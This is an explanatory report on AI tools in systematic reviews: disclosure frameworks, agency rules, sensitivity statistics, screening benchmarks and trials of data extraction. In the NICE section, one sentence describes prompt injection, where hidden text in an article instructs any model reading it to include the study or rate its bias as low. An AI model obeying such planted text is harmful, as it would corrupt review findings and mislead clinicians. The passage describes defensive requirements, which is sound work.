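**Transparency** covers licensing, copyright, data protection, conflicts of interest, and whether the vendor will train its models on uploaded material. This vendor promises not to train on uploads, and it names its investors.

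The assessment ends in one of three decisions. A team can *proceed* if the tool has strong evidence for the proposed use and well-understood, manageable risks. It can *proceed with mitigations* if the tool is promising but the evidence has gaps or the risks need monitoring. It should *not proceed* if the tool is unvalidated, too opaque to assess, or carries risks the team can't reduce.

The falls team should proceed, but with mitigations, because nobody has tested the tool on exercise trials or tested its current version. Without the university study, the only evidence would have been the vendor's own figures, and Flemyng lists that situation as a reason to stop. Other reasons to stop include a validation that nobody can replicate, outputs that nobody can audit, and a developer who doesn't answer questions.

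Language models can't currently get a better verdict than this, because Flemyng recommends mitigations for all of them on the grounds that people don't understand their inner workings well enough. The framework therefore rules out the worst of these models and attaches conditions to the rest.

### Validation and verification

Most of the conditions require either validation, which means showing beforehand that a tool works for a task, or verification, which means checking its outputs afterwards. Thomas and Hair want validation within the review when AI is used for screening, data extraction or quality assessment. They want human verification when it is used to formulate the question, draft text or translate a search from one database's format to another's.

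For most of these tasks, the division is practical. A person can read and correct a translated search or a drafted paragraph in minutes. Checking a screening tool's rejections would mean reading every rejected record, so the tool would save almost no time. Data extraction fits this division less well, because a person can check each number against the article. Flemyng's own advice is less strict and allows either verification or validation for tools based on language models.

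A team can validate a tool through a study within a review, which is an experiment on review methods that takes place inside a review actually being made. Cochrane is running one across roughly 15 review updates. A single team has far less data. Suppose two people in the falls review screen a random sample of 2,000 of the 10,000 records and compare their decisions with the tool's. The sample should contain about eight relevant records. If the tool keeps all *n* relevant records in a sample, the lower limit *L* of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is given by

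Lⁿ = 0.025

With *n* = 8, *L* is 63%, so even after doing a fifth of the screening by hand and seeing a perfect result, the team couldn't rule out that the tool misses a third of the relevant studies.

If an earlier review of the same question included 30 trials and the tool kept all of them, the lower limit would rise to 88%. But the earlier review is public, so the model may have seen it in training. Validation within a review of this size can expose a bad tool, but the team still depends on outside tests covering many reviews to show that a tool is good.

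### Disclosing the tool

Flemyng and colleagues provide a template for the protocol, with blanks for the product, version, date, developer, purpose, settings, justification and limitations. The falls team would enter the screening product and its version, describe the sample that two people will check, cite the vendor's and the university's tests, and acknowledge that neither set of tests covered exercise.

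The 2025 template had no blank for human oversight. The later version in Flemyng's guide adds one for authors to state how they reviewed, verified or overrode the AI's outputs. This is an improvement because readers can now tell whether a team checked every decision or only a sample.

### How the rules reach practice

Cochrane has the most direct means of enforcement because it decides what to publish under its name. It has added a subheading for AI disclosure to all its reviews and is training its editorial teams to understand AI. In October it taught the handover framework in a public webinar, *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*. It also applied the framework when scoring products for its own trial.

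For reporting, Flemyng and Lenkewitz refer authors to PRISMA's 2021 notes on automation tools. Those notes predate today's language models, so Cochrane's template requires much more detail.

Cochrane has separate rules for rapid reviews, in which teams take shortcuts to meet a deadline, often by having one person do work that normally takes two. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) says that review teams should not fully automate any step, and that a person must verify all AI outputs and make the final decisions. It encourages using AI as a second check, for example to re-examine abstracts that a lone reviewer has rejected. It warns that pressure for speed makes AI both attractive and risky, and cites a review of evaluations in which AI tools made wrong inclusion decisions in a median of 10% of cases and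 wrong extractions in 14%.

Cochrane's rule for rapid reviews is thus stricter than its general rule, even though the general rule governs reviews that are supposed to be more rigorous. Under Flemyng and Lenkewitz's example, a validated tool could reject records that no person reads, which the rapid review rule does not allow. "Human oversight" therefore means different things in the two rules.

Health agencies also write rules for companies that want a public health system to pay for their products. NICE evaluates treatments for the National Health Service in England, and the evidence companies submit to it often includes a systematic review. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* says that companies should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and should discuss their plans with NICE first. AI may augment human work but not replace it. Companies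 must declare, explain and validate their use of AI, and present the results of the validation. They remain accountable for everything they submit.

NICE also requires companies to give evidence of their precautions against malicious text inserted into a model's input. For example, someone could hide a sentence in an article that instructs any model reading it to include the study or rate its risk of bias as low.

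Canada's Drug Agency (2025) adopted all of NICE's positions with small changes, mainly a Canadian definition of AI, references to Canadian law and some ethical principles. It considers the use of language models less well established for data extraction than for searching and screening. Neither agency gives an accuracy figure.

In the United States, a National Academies committee is revising the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards. Its remit includes the "appropriate use and human oversight of AI", and it must also propose a way to keep the standards current as methods change. The committee held webinars on AI in April and May and has not yet released its report.

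### Why there is no accuracy threshold

None of these rules sets a limit on missed studies that an overseer could cite to reject a tool. Flemyng acknowledges the gap and calls thresholds essential for accountability and consistent decisions. She leaves them open because reviewers don't agree on how well a tool should perform or how confident they should be in the measurement, and because the answer may differ between tools. She expects agreement to develop as teams publish evaluations. Cochrane's own trial has thresholds, but they aren't binding on anyone else.

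*Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports a survey of what people would accept, which received 92 responses. Respondents expected more accurate searching and screening in systematic reviews than in other kinds of review, and they supported AI as long as its errors didn't affect a review's findings. Some were unsure what precision and sensitivity meant in the questions, which makes the answers a weak basis for a rule.

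The respondents' condition is hard to turn into a sensitivity figure, because the harm from a missed study depends on the review. Missing two studies out of 40, as in the falls review, will usually change little. At the same 95% sensitivity, a review with four relevant studies has about a 19% chance of missing at least one, and that study may be a quarter of the evidence.

Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, would put less weight on outcomes. In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), he argues that a transparent, well-documented process can serve as the gold standard, since people already tolerate some error in purely human reviews. But reviewers have grounds to trust the human process, because the crowd trial in the previous section measured how much a second screener helps. They would have similar grounds to trust a documented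 AI process only after someone has measured its errors too.

The variation between reviews is a good argument against a universal sensitivity threshold, but each team can still set its own, and Flemyng advises teams to do so in advance. The disclosure template has no field for this threshold, so a team could measure a sensitivity of 88%, decide afterwards that 85% was enough, and still complete the form honestly. If the protocol had to state a threshold before the test, an overseer could hold the team to it, and no organisation would have to set one for every review.

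### Who is bound, and who wrote the rules

The joint statement binds people who publish with the four organisations, and the agencies' positions bind those who submit evidence to them. Other journals can choose whether to adopt the same rules. A company whose product answers doctors' questions with instant summaries has no editor or commissioner who can demand a disclosure.

The rules also do not include any certification. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* explains how the company designed its tools to align with RAISE, and states that RAISE's authors have not endorsed it. A buyer who sees "aligned with RAISE" in an advertisement is therefore reading the vendor's own assessment. Informal pressure sometimes works, however. Flemyng reports that some developers published missing information after Cochrane asked for it.

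The people who wrote the rules also overlap heavily with those who endorsed them and those who build tools. Nine of the joint statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE. One of them, James Thomas, disclosed in a biography for the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) that he designed the review software EPPI-Reviewer and provides machine learning services to Cochrane and others. The joint statement's declaration of interests lists his role in RAISE but not the software. RAISE's worked example of the handover framework is Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials. Thomas and another RAISE author, Anna Noel-Storr, were among those who published the classifier's development and evaluation.

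None of this shows that the rules favour anyone's product. Unusually good evidence supports the classifier, and people who have built and tested such tools know best how they fail. But these authors also have reasons to want reviewers to adopt AI, and a threshold set too high could exclude their own tools as well as others'.

The American committee could provide a more independent check, though it has consulted much the same group of people. Thomas and Hair spoke to the committee in April and proposed that it adopt the joint statement's four conditions. Four days later, according to the National Academies' agenda, it heard from the leader of Cochrane's trial and the makers of the two products in that trial. One committee member, Issa Dahabreh, co-founded a company that develops machine learning for clinical research. If the committee adopts the four conditions as they stand, the new American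 standards will have no accuracy threshold either.

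## Does automated searching and screening find the relevant studies?

The share of relevant studies that an AI tool finds varies widely between reviews. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025), GPT-5 screened the records from two mental health reviews and found 90% of the included studies in one and 52% in the other.

Like most tests of screening, theirs was retrospective, comparing the model's decisions with those in finished reviews. The results of such a test mean little if the reviewers' decisions are wrong or if the model has already seen them. Later sections cover trials inside working reviews and systems such as otto-SR that attempt a whole review.

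### Searching

A study that the search misses never reaches the screening stage, so even a perfect screener can't recover it.

A language model can write the Boolean query for a conventional database search. The main danger is that the query omits a synonym. If the query for the falls review requires the phrase "community-dwelling", it will miss every trial that describes its participants only as "living at home". But a librarian can read the query, notice the gap and add the missing phrase.

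Products that search by meaning, such as Elicit, return a ranked list, and readers can't tell from the query what the search leaves out. Most of a short list can be relevant even when the search has missed relevant studies. Suppose a search assistant returns 50 records for the falls review and 30 of them are relevant. Its precision is 60%, compared with 0.4% for the conventional search, which returned 10,000 records, but its sensitivity is only 75% because it misses 10 of the 40 relevant records.

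A team could also drop the search query and have a model read everything a database adds. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a million biomedical articles appear each year, which is over 80,000 a month. A model with a specificity of 95% would pass on more than 4,000 irrelevant articles every month. Reducing that to about 80 would require a specificity of 99.9%, well above what most models achieve in the screening tests below.

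To test a search retrospectively, researchers count how many of a finished review's included studies it retrieves. This favours the original search, because a trial that the original search missed is usually absent from the review's list, so a new search that finds the trial gets no credit and appears less precise. Even rerunning the original search is difficult. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) repeated the published searches of 23 Cochrane reviews and often got a different number of records than the reviews had reported.

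The screening tests below all start from records that a search had already retrieved. A score of 95% in such a test means the model found 95% of the relevant studies among those records. It doesn't measure how well an automated search would do.

### Near-perfect scores

Some of the best screening results come from a team that tested models on its own reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) used three models from 2024 and early 2025 to screen titles and abstracts for five reviews from one department at Mahidol University in Bangkok. The reviews covered topics from hernia prevention to the cost of heart failure drugs. Across all five, Gemini 2.0 Flash found 179 of 181 relevant studies, Llama 3.1 found 176 and Qwen 2.5 found 148. Gemini also rejected 94% of the 10,638 irrelevant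 records, so more than a fifth of the records it kept were relevant.

The instructions favoured inclusion. The models had to check the population, the intervention and comparison, the outcome and the study design in turn, and could reject a study only if its abstract contradicted a criterion, not if it omitted the relevant information. The lead reviewers on each project refined the wording of the instructions using five example records. The leniency led to some silly errors that a reviewer can correct in a minute. For example, Llama accepted a hernia study in rodents because the findings might be relevant to humans.

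The people refining these instructions knew what their own criteria meant. A team screening for its own review would have the same advantage, but most researchers running retrospective tests have only the published criteria. The test was still easier than real screening, because the team first removed 545 records whose full text it couldn't get.

Sanghera and colleagues tested six models of the 2024 generation, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a wider range of reviews, covering all 23 in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library. They began with 800 records, made up of every included study and 23 randomly chosen rejected records from each review, and varied how strongly the instructions favoured inclusion. When the instructions strongly favoured it, GPT-3.5 found every included study, while the best of three human researchers screening the same records found 77.5%.

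The team then chose one set of instructions for each of five models and ran each model on all 119,695 records. Sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100%, but precision was only 0.4% to 9.6%. At a precision of 0.4%, reviewers would have to read 250 full articles to find each one that belonged in the review.

The larger test did not check sensitivity independently. The team had picked the instructions for GPT-3.5 because with them it found every relevant study in the 800-record set, and the larger set added only irrelevant records. RAISE's rule about separate test records is meant to prevent this.

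The paper also reports 66 pairs, either two models or a model and a person, that found every relevant study in the smaller test. A pair kept a record if either member did. The most precise pairs of models all included GPT-3.5 with the heavily biased instructions, which found every relevant study on its own. A partner could only add irrelevant records, so these pairs can't have been better than GPT-3.5 by itself. The smaller test also made the pairs look far more precise than they would be in practice. Their best precision was 45.8% on the smaller test's 800 records but 14.5% on the full set, according to the journal version that Sanghera and colleagues published in 2025.

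A test set with an unusually high share of relevant records inflates precision. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a very small model on 315 labelled abstracts from a review of generative AI in computing education. On 56 further abstracts, of which 17 were relevant, its precision was 89%. On the remaining 8,277, of which 34 were relevant, it was 2.7%. Sensitivity fell only from 94% to 91%. The training and test sets together contained 138 of the 172 relevant records, so a team that labelled enough abstracts to train the model this way would already have found most of its studies.

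### How the instructions change the result

Adam and colleagues measured how much the wording of the instructions matters. They tested 515 versions on four medical reviews with three models from 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral Large), once on titles and once on abstracts, for a total of 12,360 runs. Mean sensitivity was 83.6%. Mean specificity was 36.6% in the paper's abstract and 38.6% in its results table; the second figure fits the accuracy the paper reports. Keeping 83.6% of records at random would give the same sensitivity and a specificity of 16.4%, so the models did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

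Average sensitivity ranged from 35.6% to 98.8% across prompts. The prompt with the highest sensitivity described the model only as a world-class clinical researcher and gave no inclusion criteria. Without criteria for rejecting records, the models kept nearly everything, and specificity was 8.7%. Including the review's criteria in the prompt raised average specificity from 28% to 53% but lowered sensitivity by almost five percentage points.

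Instructions that find more of the relevant studies save less time. Adam and colleagues estimate that the best-balanced instructions would save a typical review more than eight weeks, but those instructions missed 28% of the relevant studies. The most sensitive instructions would save just over one week.

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, seem at first to disagree about criteria. They tested 22 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, and found that spelling out the inclusion and exclusion criteria improved screening by 28.8%. Their measure was the F₂ score, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* and gives more weight to sensitivity:

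F₂ = 5PS / (4P + S)

This score can rise even when sensitivity falls, if precision rises enough. An overseer who reads that detailed instructions "improve screening" therefore needs to check whether they improved sensitivity.

Teams can do much better by tuning the instructions to each review. Adam and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which researchers did this for ten reviews with a version of GPT-4 and reached a mean sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 85.2% over 48,425 records. But tuning needs labelled records, and in a new review somebody has to label them first.

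### Differences between reviews, and newer models

GPT-5 found 57 of the 63 included studies in the first of Godhwani and Benrimoh's two reviews, which covered digital phenotyping (tracking mental health through data from phones and other devices). It found 37 of 71 in the second, on early symptoms that precede psychosis. The eight models they ran on the first review, mostly of the GPT-5 generation, found between 52% and 100% of its studies. Results on the second ranged from 14% to 85%. The second review's criteria required studies to report what proportion of patients had the early symptoms, which an abstract can easily leave out.

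The share of relevant papers that LLM screening misses varies even more across software engineering reviews. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested screening on 24 reviews with 34,528 records. Averaged over nine models, the share missed ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another, and it varied more between reviews than between models.

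The October 2026 paper also compared seven older models, such as GPT-4o, with eight newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To save money, the team ran most of the newer models on a sample of 1,726 records. Average sensitivity was 51% for the older models and 41% for the newer ones, while average precision rose from 58% to 64%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest precision, at 75%, but found only 38% of the relevant papers, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.

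Huotala and colleagues conclude that progress has largely stalled. They rely mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four kinds of correct and incorrect decision in one number, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average over reviews rose from 0.347 to 0.365. But the newer models are stricter and so lose more studies, which matters for a first screen and is not visible in the coefficient. They might still be useful if instructions or a lower threshold could make them more lenient, but the team leaves that question to future work. The team also ran six of the eight newer models at a low setting for reasoning effort and describes their results as a lower bound.

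Unclear criteria explain some of the variation. One review of minimum viable products (early versions of a product, released to test demand) had an inclusion criterion that began "Do not mainly comprise". The eight newer models barely agreed on how to apply it, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. When the researchers turned it into a plainly worded exclusion criterion, agreement rose to 0.75. They rewrote the criteria for seven of the reviews with poor results in the same way. The clearer wording often helped the models agree but seldom made them correct, and they still missed 83% of the relevant papers in those reviews, down from 88%.

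The nine models that the team compared on the sample also agreed on most overall decisions, with a mean score of 0.83. Since their sensitivity was low, they must often have missed the same papers. These shared misses reduce what a second model can add under the formula for two screeners given earlier.

| Test | Models | Reviews | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghera and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 Cochrane | 76–100% | 0.4–10% |
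| Adam and colleagues | Llama 3, Mistral Large | 4 medical | 84% (mean) | 19% (mean) |
| Looareesuwan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | 5 medical | 77–100% | 6–64% |
| Godhwani and Benrimoh | Mostly GPT-5 generation | 2 mental health | 14–100% | 2–42% |
| Huotala and colleagues, newer models | GPT-5.5 generation | 24 software engineering | 33–48% | 57–75% |

The precision figures are not comparable across rows because the share of relevant records differs. It was 21% in the software engineering sample and well under 1% in some of the medical reviews. The sensitivity figures are easier to compare, but they also depend on what each team counted as relevant.

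### What counts as correct

In a retrospective test, the reference standard can be either the records that reviewers kept after reading the abstracts or only the studies included in the finished review. In Godhwani and Benrimoh's first review, human reviewers kept 191 abstracts and included 63 studies. GPT-5 kept 57% of the 191 and 90% of the 63. Both figures come from the same GPT-5 decisions, so the difference is due entirely to the choice of standard.

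The second standard is better for estimating harm, since the review loses nothing when a model rejects a study that reviewers would have removed later. It can also judge the model's performance unfairly, because reviewers decide on final inclusion after reading the whole article, and the abstract sometimes lacks the detail that decided it.

Published criteria may also leave out things the review's authors knew, which could be why the three researchers in the Cochrane test did so badly. The best of them found 77.5% of the included studies, whereas single screeners in the earlier crowd trial found 86.6%. Reviews on which the models had low sensitivity also tended to be harder for the researchers, although the link was weak.

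Some of the software engineering data look odd for similar reasons. In two of the 24 reviews, every record is labelled relevant, which suggests that someone filtered the list before it entered the dataset. In another, 86% of the records were labelled relevant, and the models found only 15% of those. Some screening criteria concerned the year or place of publication, which abstracts rarely mention. Huotala and colleagues accept that some labels are probably wrong but doubt that this explains the poor results. They point to a separate study in which a review's original authors screened new papers, and the models still did only modestly well.

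Reviewers also miss relevant studies. If a model keeps a study they missed, the test counts this as an error, which makes the model's precision look too low. If the model misses the study too, the test counts a correct rejection and overstates the model's sensitivity. Both will often miss the same studies if people and models struggle with the same vague abstracts.

### Has the model seen the answers?

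A model's training data may include the published review used to test it, and so the answers to the test, a problem called contamination (see the previous section).

Adam and colleagues guarded against contamination by choosing reviews published after 1 July 2024, by which time the training data for all three models had ended. Most of the other tests can't rule it out. For example, the 23 Cochrane reviews came out in 2023, before the model versions that screened them.

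But contamination probably doesn't explain the best results. The newest of the five Bangkok reviews dates from 2026, after the release of all three models, and Gemini still found all 68 relevant studies in its test set. Contamination also can't explain the poor results in software engineering. The dataset has been public since October 2025 and the reviews for longer, so contamination should have helped the newer models, yet they found fewer relevant papers than the older ones.

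A recent publication date is not a complete safeguard, because many reviews update an earlier version that lists most of the same studies. Recent reviews that meet a researcher's other requirements are also scarce. The four that Adam and colleagues used contained only 61 relevant studies in total, so each study a model missed lowered its overall sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points.

### How little one review can prove

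Suppose a tool finds all 20 of the included studies in a finished review. The formula in the previous section gave the lower end of a two-sided interval. Here the only concern is that sensitivity might be too low, so the 2.5% becomes 5%, and the 95% lower bound *s* for a perfect score on *n* studies is:

s = 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool finds all 20 relevant studies in a test, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its recall is 86%. A tool that misses one relevant study in seven would still find all 20 about once in 20 tries.

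| Relevant studies, all found | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 59 | 95% |

To demonstrate a sensitivity of 95%, a tool must find 59 relevant studies without a miss. If it misses one, the test must include 93 relevant studies, and if it misses two, 124. The falls review has only 40, so finding all of them would not be enough.

Pooling several reviews gives a larger sample. In the Bangkok test, Gemini found 179 of 181 relevant studies, which puts the lower bound on its sensitivity at just over 96%. But pooling treats every study as equally likely to be missed, whichever review it belongs to, and the results above contradict that. Both of Gemini's misses were in the same review, where its sensitivity was 90%.

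A team choosing a tool wants to know how often it will do well on new reviews, so the number of reviews in the test matters as much as the number of studies. By the same formula, if a tool passes some threshold in all of five reviews, the lower bound on the share of similar reviews in which it would pass is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. With 23 reviews, the bound is 88%. Reaching 95% takes 59 reviews, more than any test described here covers.

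SciLitBench shows how a perfect score can mislead. Zabaleta and Lin started from 42,981 records on the automation of systematic reviews. They labelled 2,000 by hand, found 52 relevant ones, and split the labelled records into development, example and evaluation sets. They then combined the votes of several models and chose the most precise combination that found every relevant record in the evaluation set. Even if all 52 had been in that set, the lower confidence bound on recall would have been 94%. Choosing the combination for its perfect recall on those records also inflates the recall estimate.

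The team then applied this combination to the other 40,981 records. The models rejected 36,816, and the researchers checked a random 500 of those by hand and found two relevant papers. Zabaleta and Lin describe this 0.4% error rate as low, which it is as a share of the rejected records, but it implies about 147 missed papers across all 36,816. People confirmed 1,767 relevant papers among the records that the models kept, so sensitivity was probably about 92%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18 to about 530 missed papers, which puts sensitivity between 77% and 99%.

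### When to stop reading a ranked list

Tools that rank records leave the final decision to people. They stop reading at some point and treat the remaining records as rejected, so the sensitivity of the process depends on when they stop.

Suppose the falls team has read 3,700 of its 10,000 records in ranked order and found 38 relevant studies. The next 300 records are all irrelevant, and the team considers stopping. If three relevant records were scattered at random among the 6,300 left before this run, there would still be an 86% chance that none appeared in the next 300. A good ranking makes the run more reassuring, because it should have put relevant records near the top, but the run provides no information about any that the tool ranked badly.

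A random sample from the unread records gives a firmer answer. With 38 studies found, sensitivity is at least 95% if no more than two relevant records remain, so the team needs to rule out three or more. If three remain and the team reads a random fraction *f* of the 6,000 unread records, the chance of missing all three is about (1 − f)³. This chance is 5% when *f* is 63%, or about 3,790 records. If none of those is relevant, the team can stop with 95% confidence, having read 7,790 of its 10,000 records and saved only 22% of the work.

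The rule saves much more work when there are more relevant studies. If the team had found 380, it could miss 20 and still meet its sensitivity target, so it would need to rule out having missed 21 or more. The equation becomes (1 − f)²¹ = 0.05, and a sample of about 800 records is enough. Reviews with few relevant studies therefore can't save much work by stopping early unless the reviewers accept lower sensitivity or a weaker guarantee.

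A fixed cut-off on the tool's probability score avoids this reading, but its reliability depends on the quality of the scores. A cut-off that works in one review may miss studies in another, so a team has to check it against records that people have read.

### Can a model tell when it is unsure?

Some teams, like the one behind the emergency department review, have people read the records for which a model's confidence is low. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

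Researchers usually measure calibration with two scores, and zero is the best possible value for both. For the expected calibration error, they group decisions by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

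Godhwani and Benrimoh built OLIVER, software that requires models to give a confidence score between 0 and 1. Measured against the final inclusions, single models had very large calibration errors, from 0.38 to 0.69 in the first review and from 0.43 to 0.79 in the second. GPT-5 had an error of 0.43 in the second review even though it made the right decision on 97% of the records.

The researchers then paired models. The second model was given the first one's decision and either endorsed or corrected it, and the researchers averaged the two confidence scores. In the second review, pairing Grok 4 Fast with GPT-5 nano reduced the calibration error to between 0.14 and 0.19, and the Brier score to between 0.03 and 0.05. But these pairs found only 31% to 44% of the included studies.

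The better scores mean little because relevant records are rare. Only 71 of the 7,741 records belonged in the review. A program that rejected every record with complete confidence would find none of them, but its Brier score would be 0.009, better than that of any of the pairs.

A perfectly calibrated model might still miss too many relevant studies. If it rejects 9,000 records with 99% confidence, 90 of them are relevant. The falls review has only 40 relevant studies. To miss no more than two of them among 9,464 rejections, a model must be correct in about 99.98% of its rejections, and a team would need thousands of labelled records to tell 99.98% from 99%.

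In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the practical version of this idea on ten reviews. GPT-4.1 mini screened about 9,500 records, and the larger GPT-4.1 rescreened the 13% for which the smaller model's stated confidence was below 0.9. The average F₁ score, which weights precision and sensitivity equally, rose from 0.552 to 0.563. Either most of the errors were in decisions with stated confidence of 0.9 or above, or the larger model repeated the smaller model's errors. A person checking the same 13% might have corrected more of those decisions, but would still not have seen the errors above the cutoff.

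## What have trials inside working reviews shown about screening and data extraction?

The screening tests in the previous section measured how often a model agrees with reviewers' decisions. A team considering the model also needs to know how many of its mistakes people will catch, and how much time it saves once they have checked its work. The best way to find out is to use it in a review in progress, where people have deadlines and nobody has yet published the answers.

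Tests that simplify the task can overstate how accurately a model extracts data. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* found that Claude 2 and GPT-4 extracted 98.7% and 100% of data items correctly when the researchers supplied selected passages from each article. In a real review, the tool gets the whole PDF and has to find the right passage or table, which is a large part of the job.

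Estimates of time saved are even less reliable. Godhwani and Benrimoh calculate that their software would cut human screening time for their larger review from 129 hours to 64.5. They assume 30 seconds per abstract and replace one of two screeners with a model, so the estimated saving is 50% however well the model performs. They don't count the time people would spend settling disagreements with the model.

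*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compares 20 hours of processing for about 9,100 records with an estimated 385 hours of human labour, and calls the gain "conditional efficiency", not evidence that AI can replace experts. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) warns that machine and human times describe different things. In that review, GPT-5.4 took 52 minutes to screen the records and produce a spreadsheet when it received them all at once, and 142 minutes in batches of ten. The model's time included periods when nobody was working, while the human team's time left out about three hours of meetings and practice screening.

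*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* included human review in its measure of extraction time. The model took 26.6 seconds per study, but the whole process with human review took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than people working alone. Human review took up nearly all of those 14 minutes, so a faster model would save almost nothing more, and saving much more time would require checking less.

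### Data extraction in six working reviews

The most informative trial so far is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), a study within reviews published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. In six ongoing reviews of interventions, it compared data extraction by a version of Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. Adjudicators compared the two sets of data without knowing which process had produced which. The trial covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items.

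| | AI, then human check (95% confidence interval) | People only (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% (90.4–91.6) | 89.0% (88.3–89.6) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6–90.1) | 86.5% (85.7–87.3) |
| Precision | 99.2% (99.0–99.4) | 98.9% (98.6–99.1) |
| Incorrect items | 9.0% (8.4–9.6) | 11.0% (10.4–11.7) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |

The AI-assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. For the 40 studies included in the falls review, that would be about 27 hours, less than one person's working week in a project that typically takes more than a year. At 148 items per study, the falls team would extract about 5,900 items. It would make roughly 530 errors with AI, about 150 of them major, compared with 650 without AI, about 160 of them major.

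Most errors in both processes were omissions. Precision was about 99%, so an item that either process recorded was almost always right. Invented numbers, the error reviewers fear most from a language model, must therefore have been rare after the human check. Omissions are harder for a checker to catch, because confirming the numbers in a completed table only requires looking each one up in the article, while noticing what the table lacks requires rereading the article.

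The two-point difference in accuracy is less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest. Their width is what the standard formula gives for 9,341 independent items, but items from the same study are not independent, since a badly written article causes many errors at once. If each study contributes *m* items and the correlation between items in a study is ρ, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of

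1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 148 items per study and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 8.35. The trial would then be as informative as about 1,100 independent items, and each accuracy figure would be uncertain by almost two percentage points either way. Comparing the two processes directly would recover some of the lost precision, because both covered the same studies. The safe conclusion is that the AI-assisted process was about as accurate as people and took less time.

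Deciding what counts as an error also took judgement, which Gartlehner and colleagues list as a limitation. The two processes disagreed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so on at least 2.8% of items the two answers differed and the adjudicators marked neither as wrong. The team also found it hard to track time consistently, so the 41 minutes is approximate.

The trial doesn't show how well Claude performed by itself, because a person corrected its output before anyone scored it. The main results don't separate the model's mistakes from the ones the person missed. They support using AI with a full human check, but provide little evidence about using it with a partial check or none. The published conclusion is also more modest than the preprint's. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, says that a language model "can improve accuracy",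 while the journal article says that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative". The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and RTI International, a research institute where Gartlehner works, funded the study.

### Comparisons with human extraction

Several smaller studies compare a model's data extraction with human extraction, and most treat the human extraction as correct. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 20 randomised trials. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues, 2025) used articles from an ongoing review and reached the conclusion stated in its title. The custom ChatGPT study found agreement of 91.45% in one review and 89.31% in another.

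These agreement figures are hard to interpret because people make mistakes too. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor, such as rounding. In the *Annals* trial, people working without AI got 11% wrong, so a flawless model would agree with them on only about 89% of items. A model that agrees with people 90% of the time could be very accurate, or it could be making the same mistakes.

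Better reference data reduce this problem. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* compared the output of two AI tools with already published data that two researchers had extracted independently. A researcher from outside the original reviews validated the comparisons, and another settled discrepancies. These checks catch scoring errors, but not items that both original extractors missed.

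### Screening in working reviews

There is less evidence of this kind for screening. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* describes an AI-assisted review run alongside a traditional one in health economics and outcomes research. People screened 52 of the 1,359 records, and a tool called Robot Screener then screened the rest. After it had screened about a quarter of these, its sensitivity was 82% and its precision 40%. Its sensitivity then stayed between 82% and 87%. The tool kept 251 records, compared with 89 in the traditional review.

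The 82% figure means the tool rejected nearly one in five of the records that people kept, though the paper presents it as reassuring. Some of those records would have been excluded at the full-text stage anyway, so the loss to the finished review may have been smaller. The result comes from a single review, and the main question is what a team would have done with the rejected records.

*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports a much more favourable result for people working with AI. Participants using the TrialMind system spent 44.2% less time screening, and their sensitivity was a relative 71.4% higher. But the study had only two participants, who had to pick the ten most promising records out of 100. This quota forces a person without a ranking to leave out anything beyond the tenth choice, whereas reviewers normally keep every record that might qualify.

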